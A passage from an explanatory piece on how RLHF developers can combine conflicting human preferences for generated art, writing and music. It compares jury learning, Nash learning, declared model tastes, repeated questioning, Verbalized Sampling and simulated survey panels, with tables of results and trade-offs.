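With enough data, personal rewards can correct for an unrepresentative mix of annotators, keep one user's taste from overriding another's, and preserve disagreement. They don't remove shared biases, because a user's own hurried ratings may also favour whatever is easiest to process.

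### Choosing a jury

Developers who need one verdict for everyone can at least decide openly whose judgments count. *Jury Learning* (Mitchell Gordon and co-authors, 2022) proposes a way to do this. A model is trained to predict how each annotator in a dataset would answer. The developer then specifies the makeup of a jury, such as three trained writers among twelve members. The system draws annotators who fit, predicts their answers and combines those answers into a verdict.

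In a test on harmful online comments, practitioners who designed their own juries chose diverse ones, which changed 14% of the classifications. This shows that a jury's composition matters, but not which classifications were better.

The MFA writers' votes show how much a few jurors can shift the result. If each juror chose the prompted AI text as often as others in their group did, a jury of twelve general readers would give it 57% of the votes on average. Replacing three of them with MFA writers would lower that to just under 50%.

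Someone still has to choose the experts, and experts disagree. In *AUV-Bench* (2026), professionals rated the appearance of user interfaces on eight criteria. Averaging three professionals' ratings was more reliable than using one professional's, but the professionals still differed noticeably. So a developer who picks three experts is also picking among experts' tastes.

Differences in how experts use a rating scale can also give some of them extra influence when their scores are averaged. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators' average scores for images ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. One annotator used the lowest or highest score 10% of the time, while another did so 81% of the time. Suppose one expert rates picture A 5 and picture B 1, and another rates them 3 and 4. The experts disagree about which is better, but A averages 4 and B averages 2.5, so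 A ranks higher because the first expert's scores are further apart.

Paired comparisons avoid this because each choice counts once. In the same project, correlations between individual annotators' rankings and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 with comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 with separate scores.

A jury can correct a wrong mix of annotators. The aesthetic evidence supports expert juries mainly for judging craft, where professional judges of young artists' work agreed much more than non-experts did. It gives little reason to let experts decide what the public should enjoy. RLHF can also amplify the majority view within a jury, as it does with any other majority.

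### Other ways of counting votes

A developer can keep the same annotators and combine their preferences differently. In Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and co-authors introduced in 2023, a model predicts how often people prefer one output to another instead of giving each output a score. The generator then learns to win at least half of its comparisons against any rival generator.

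Nash learning fixes some faults of the pooled reward. In the earlier example with five people and three colours, a majority preferred blue to each other colour, but the pooled reward ranked red first. Nash learning would choose blue (leaving aside any KL penalty), and would still do so if a second, nearly identical green were added. If majorities preferred simple pictures to medium ones, medium to complex, and complex to simple, all by equal margins, it would produce each kind a third of the time.

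Despite this randomness, Nash learning doesn't generally preserve minority tastes. In the divided crowd, any generator that sometimes produced B would lose more than half of its comparisons against one that always produced A. The best strategy is therefore to produce A every time, so the 30% who prefer B never get it.

A random ballot would protect the minority. This rule picks one annotator at random and produces that person's favourite output, so if 70% of annotators prefer A and 30% prefer B, A appears 70% of the time and B 30%. Developers can't ask annotators to rank every possible output, but Xiao and colleagues' replacement for the KL penalty is designed to match outputs to votes in a similar way, and it partly succeeded.

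Whether a random ballot helps depends on how many outputs each person sees. Suppose group 1, with 60% of the people, rates the simple picture 9 and the complex one 1, and group 2 does the reverse. With one output per person, a random ballot gives group 1 an average of 5.8 and group 2 an average of 4.2. Both would do better with the medium picture, which everyone rates 6. With four independent outputs, each person can pick a favourite, and the averages rise to about 8.8 and 8.0.

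Matching the votes therefore corrects amplification, and it works best in services that show several outputs. People disagree strongly over abstract and figurative art, which is a good reason to use it there. But it can't correct a wrong mixture of annotators or a bias they all share, because it relies on the votes as given.

### Declaring one taste

Some developers respond to disagreement by choosing one taste and openly stating their choice. The image company Krea did this with FLUX.1 Krea, developed with Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX generators. The model came out on 31 July 2025, according to The Decoder's *BFL and Krea release FLUX.1 Krea*.

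The blog post *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) quotes Krea's argument that pooled preferences are useful for matters with a right answer, such as anatomy or the spelling of text in a picture, but harmful for aesthetics. In Krea's example, one user loves high-fashion photography and another likes minimalist drawings. A model could learn either taste from that user's own ratings, but Krea argues that merging them produces a preference "not biased enough to make either party happy".

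This is a developer's claim about its own product, and it describes only one possible result of pooling. A compromise can win when both groups find it tolerable, as with the medium picture. But if 60% of annotators love fashion photography and no compromise appeals to both groups, RLHF will tend to produce fashion photography, leaving the other 40% with nothing they like.

The evidence for the finished model is limited. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* announcement calls the model "opinionated" and reports that it matched the closed model FLUX1.1 [pro] in human preference tests, but gives no figures. The tests also measure how much a general group of people likes the model, while Krea's argument is about people who share its taste.

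Independent researchers tested whether models made the pictures users asked for. In the poster *Universal Aesthetic Alignment*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared FLUX.1 Krea with DanceFlux, a related model trained for higher reward scores. In the poster's examples, FLUX.1 Krea followed requests for blurred, dim or chaotic pictures, while DanceFlux returned polished ones. For prompts that criticised war, pollution or censorship, HPSv3 scored the DanceFlux picture higher in all 20 pairs, although Guo and colleagues judged that only FLUX.1 Krea had kept the criticism. The examples may not be typical, and the two models differ in more than the taste their developers declared.

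Krea later moved away from a single look. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues describe a newer family of models meant to cover many styles. Users can supply reference pictures, mix styles and set the strength of each. The team used aesthetic scores only to remove extremely poor training pictures, since a blurry photograph may be blurry on purpose.

The final stage of Krea 2's training still relies mainly on one aesthetic reward, which the team fitted to pairwise choices with the Bradley-Terry model. People inside the company also supplied the annotations for an earlier stage. Krea 2 combines a pooled reward with controls that let users depart from it.

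Declaring a model's taste makes the developer's choice visible, though it doesn't help users who dislike that taste. If several such models exist, people can pick one that suits them. Much of taste in art is private, which is a reason to offer that choice, but it also means that a handful of models will not fit everyone.

### Asking different questions

All of these methods depend on what the annotators' answers mean. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check this before deciding how to combine the answers. An annotator may have no real preference, form one on the spot, misunderstand the question, or have a stable preference. Learning a personal reward makes sense only when the preference is stable.

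One proposal is to ask annotators the same question again in a later session, reword it, and reorder the options. Those with stable preferences should answer consistently. In two datasets about language models, the inconsistent annotators' answers leaned in a particular direction, so they did not cancel out. In 18.6% of cases, removing these annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful. Removing them also moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

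These judgments were about harm. In art, removing inconsistent people could be a mistake, because a viewer who changes their mind after a longer look may be a better guide to lasting enjoyment than one who never does. Asking people the same question more than once is therefore more useful for estimating noise than for deciding whom to exclude.

Asking 200 people twice is easily enough to tell the wavering crowd from the divided one. About 58% of the wavering crowd would repeat their choice, and the margin of error is about seven percentage points.

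Consistency checks can't detect annotators who reliably answer different questions. One may always take "good" to mean pleasant, while another always takes it to mean original. Developers should therefore ask separately about liking, interest and quality. The graduate music students, for example, agreed with everyone else about which chord progressions were interesting, but not about which they preferred. ImageReward's weaker preference for attractive faces in the tests by Mannering and colleagues suggests that careful wording may also reduce shared biases.

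Separate answers stop helping if the developer merges them into one score. VisionReward, a reward model for images, learns from separate labels for qualities such as lighting, colour and detail, but then combines them with a linear formula. According to Guo and colleagues, the resulting score puts too much weight on brightness and cheerfulness, which can penalise a picture that is meant to be dark or sad. AttriCtrl, another system they describe, aims to let users adjust qualities such as brightness, detail and realism themselves.

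Developers can also show people the same outputs again over several weeks, as Cutting did with his students. This is the only one of the eight options that could measure what people enjoy living with, and it could reveal some shared biases in first impressions. But it is slow, and the developer may have replaced the generator before the results are in.

### Recovering variety at use

Users can get more variety from a trained language model without changing the reward. Verbalized Sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, requires only a different prompt. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke.

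Zhang and colleagues reason that training pushes a model towards the most typical response to each kind of request. When they asked a model five times for one coffee joke, they got the same pun about a mug each time. But the most typical response to a request for several jokes, with a probability for each, is a varied set.

The test used 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, with 30 responses per prompt. The diversity score is 100% when a program finds no similarity in meaning between the responses.

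| Task | One response at a time | Five responses | Five responses with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Stories | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Jokes | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |

Verbalized Sampling raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, but much of the gain came from asking for several responses at once. This accounted for about 60% of the increase for stories and almost 90% for jokes, where asking for their probabilities too added little.

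People also rated pairs of poems as less alike with Verbalized Sampling, giving them an average of 2.39 on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), compared with 1.90 for ordinary prompts. The basic method lowered writing quality somewhat, especially in smaller models, though a language model rather than readers judged the quality. Larger models avoided this loss when the prompt also told them to reason first.

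Verbalized Sampling can recover only variety that the model still has. In a test with the open Tulu models, the base model's diversity score for poems was 45.4%. After preference training, it was 10.8% with ordinary prompts and about 30% with Verbalized Sampling. The recovered variety comes from the text the model learned from, not from a survey of readers, so a style that few people write in may remain rare even if many people would enjoy it.

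Developers can also protect variety during training. Krea 2 includes a language model that expands short prompts into detailed ones. Lee, Millon and colleagues found that such a model can settle on one safe style, so they added a reward for visual differences between pictures made from the same prompt. When they reduced this reward's weight too far, the variety quickly disappeared. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes learning a correction for the reward model's biases, then training the generator on the corrected reward.

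These methods partly correct amplification and the shared preference for typical outputs. They fit the evidence on poetry, where a reader may enjoy one rhymed quatrain but tire of a hundred. But people benefit from the variety only if they see it. If an application generates five poems and shows only the one with the highest pooled score, most of the benefit is lost.

### Simulated people as a substitute

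Several of these options need ratings from people who are rare among annotators. A developer might consider simulating them with a language model, and survey companies have begun to offer panels of simulated people. *Tastes without distinction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such panels reproduce taste in music.

One study gave three language models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1) descriptions of 9,249 Americans who had answered a national arts survey in 2012. Each description included the person's age, sex, race, education and income. The models were asked which of 17 kinds of music each person liked, and produced 554,940 sets of answers in total.

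Real respondents liked about a quarter of the genres, while simulated respondents liked roughly 40% to 46%. GPT-4.1 overstated liking for 10 of the 17 genres, Claude for 13 and DeepSeek for 14. Only 19% of real respondents liked folk music, compared with 82% of the respondents GPT-4.1 simulated.

The models also got wrong which tastes go together. Across all 136 pairs of genres, the strength of the link in the simulated data was almost unrelated to its strength in the survey data (r = 0.06). In the survey, liking hip-hop was only weakly linked to liking bluegrass (0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the simulated link was strong (0.61). The average strength was nearly the same in both datasets, so a developer who checked only the average would have missed the problem.

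The models often exaggerated differences between groups. Women in the survey were somewhat more likely than men to enjoy Broadway musicals, and the models made this gap several times larger. Women were also more likely to enjoy country music, but the models nearly erased that difference. A method that learns groups or fills a jury from such data would therefore represent the missing people by stereotypes.

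Newer models or fuller descriptions of each person might improve the simulation. But a developer can't check this without real answers from the group being simulated, which are the data the simulation was supposed to replace. Jury learning also predicts people's answers, but it starts from judgments those people gave.

### Comparing the options

These trials don't show how the methods rank, because each trial used its own task and baseline, and many did not involve art. A fair comparison would require training the same generator on the same ratings with each method, then asking new users to judge the outputs immediately and again some weeks later. In the meantime, developers can choose a method based on the problem they most need to fix and the data they can collect.

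| Option | Data needed | What it repairs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the spread of ratings | Several ratings per output, including those from divided panels | Discarded disagreement | Doesn't show which users hold which view |
| Learn groups or protect the worst-off | Many judgments from each annotator, with a record of who gave them | Wrong mixture; amplification between groups | May impose groups on a continuous range, or cost the majority a lot |
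| Personal reward models | Ratings or answers from each user | Wrong mixture, amplification and discarded disagreement, for users with enough data | Works poorly for new users and can return to popular choices |
| Expert weights or a jury | Each annotator's judgments, training and background | Wrong mixture | Someone has to choose the jurors |
| Outputs that match the votes | Votes that represent the users | Amplification | Can please fewer people when each sees only one output |
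| One declared taste | Ratings from people who share that taste | None of the four, but makes the choice visible | Users with other tastes need another model |
| Different questions and repeated viewing | Separate answers, repeated after some time | Discarded disagreement; some shared biases | Slower and more expensive collection |
| Variety at use | No new ratings | Part of amplification and of the bias towards typical outputs | More outputs to read, and sometimes lower quality |
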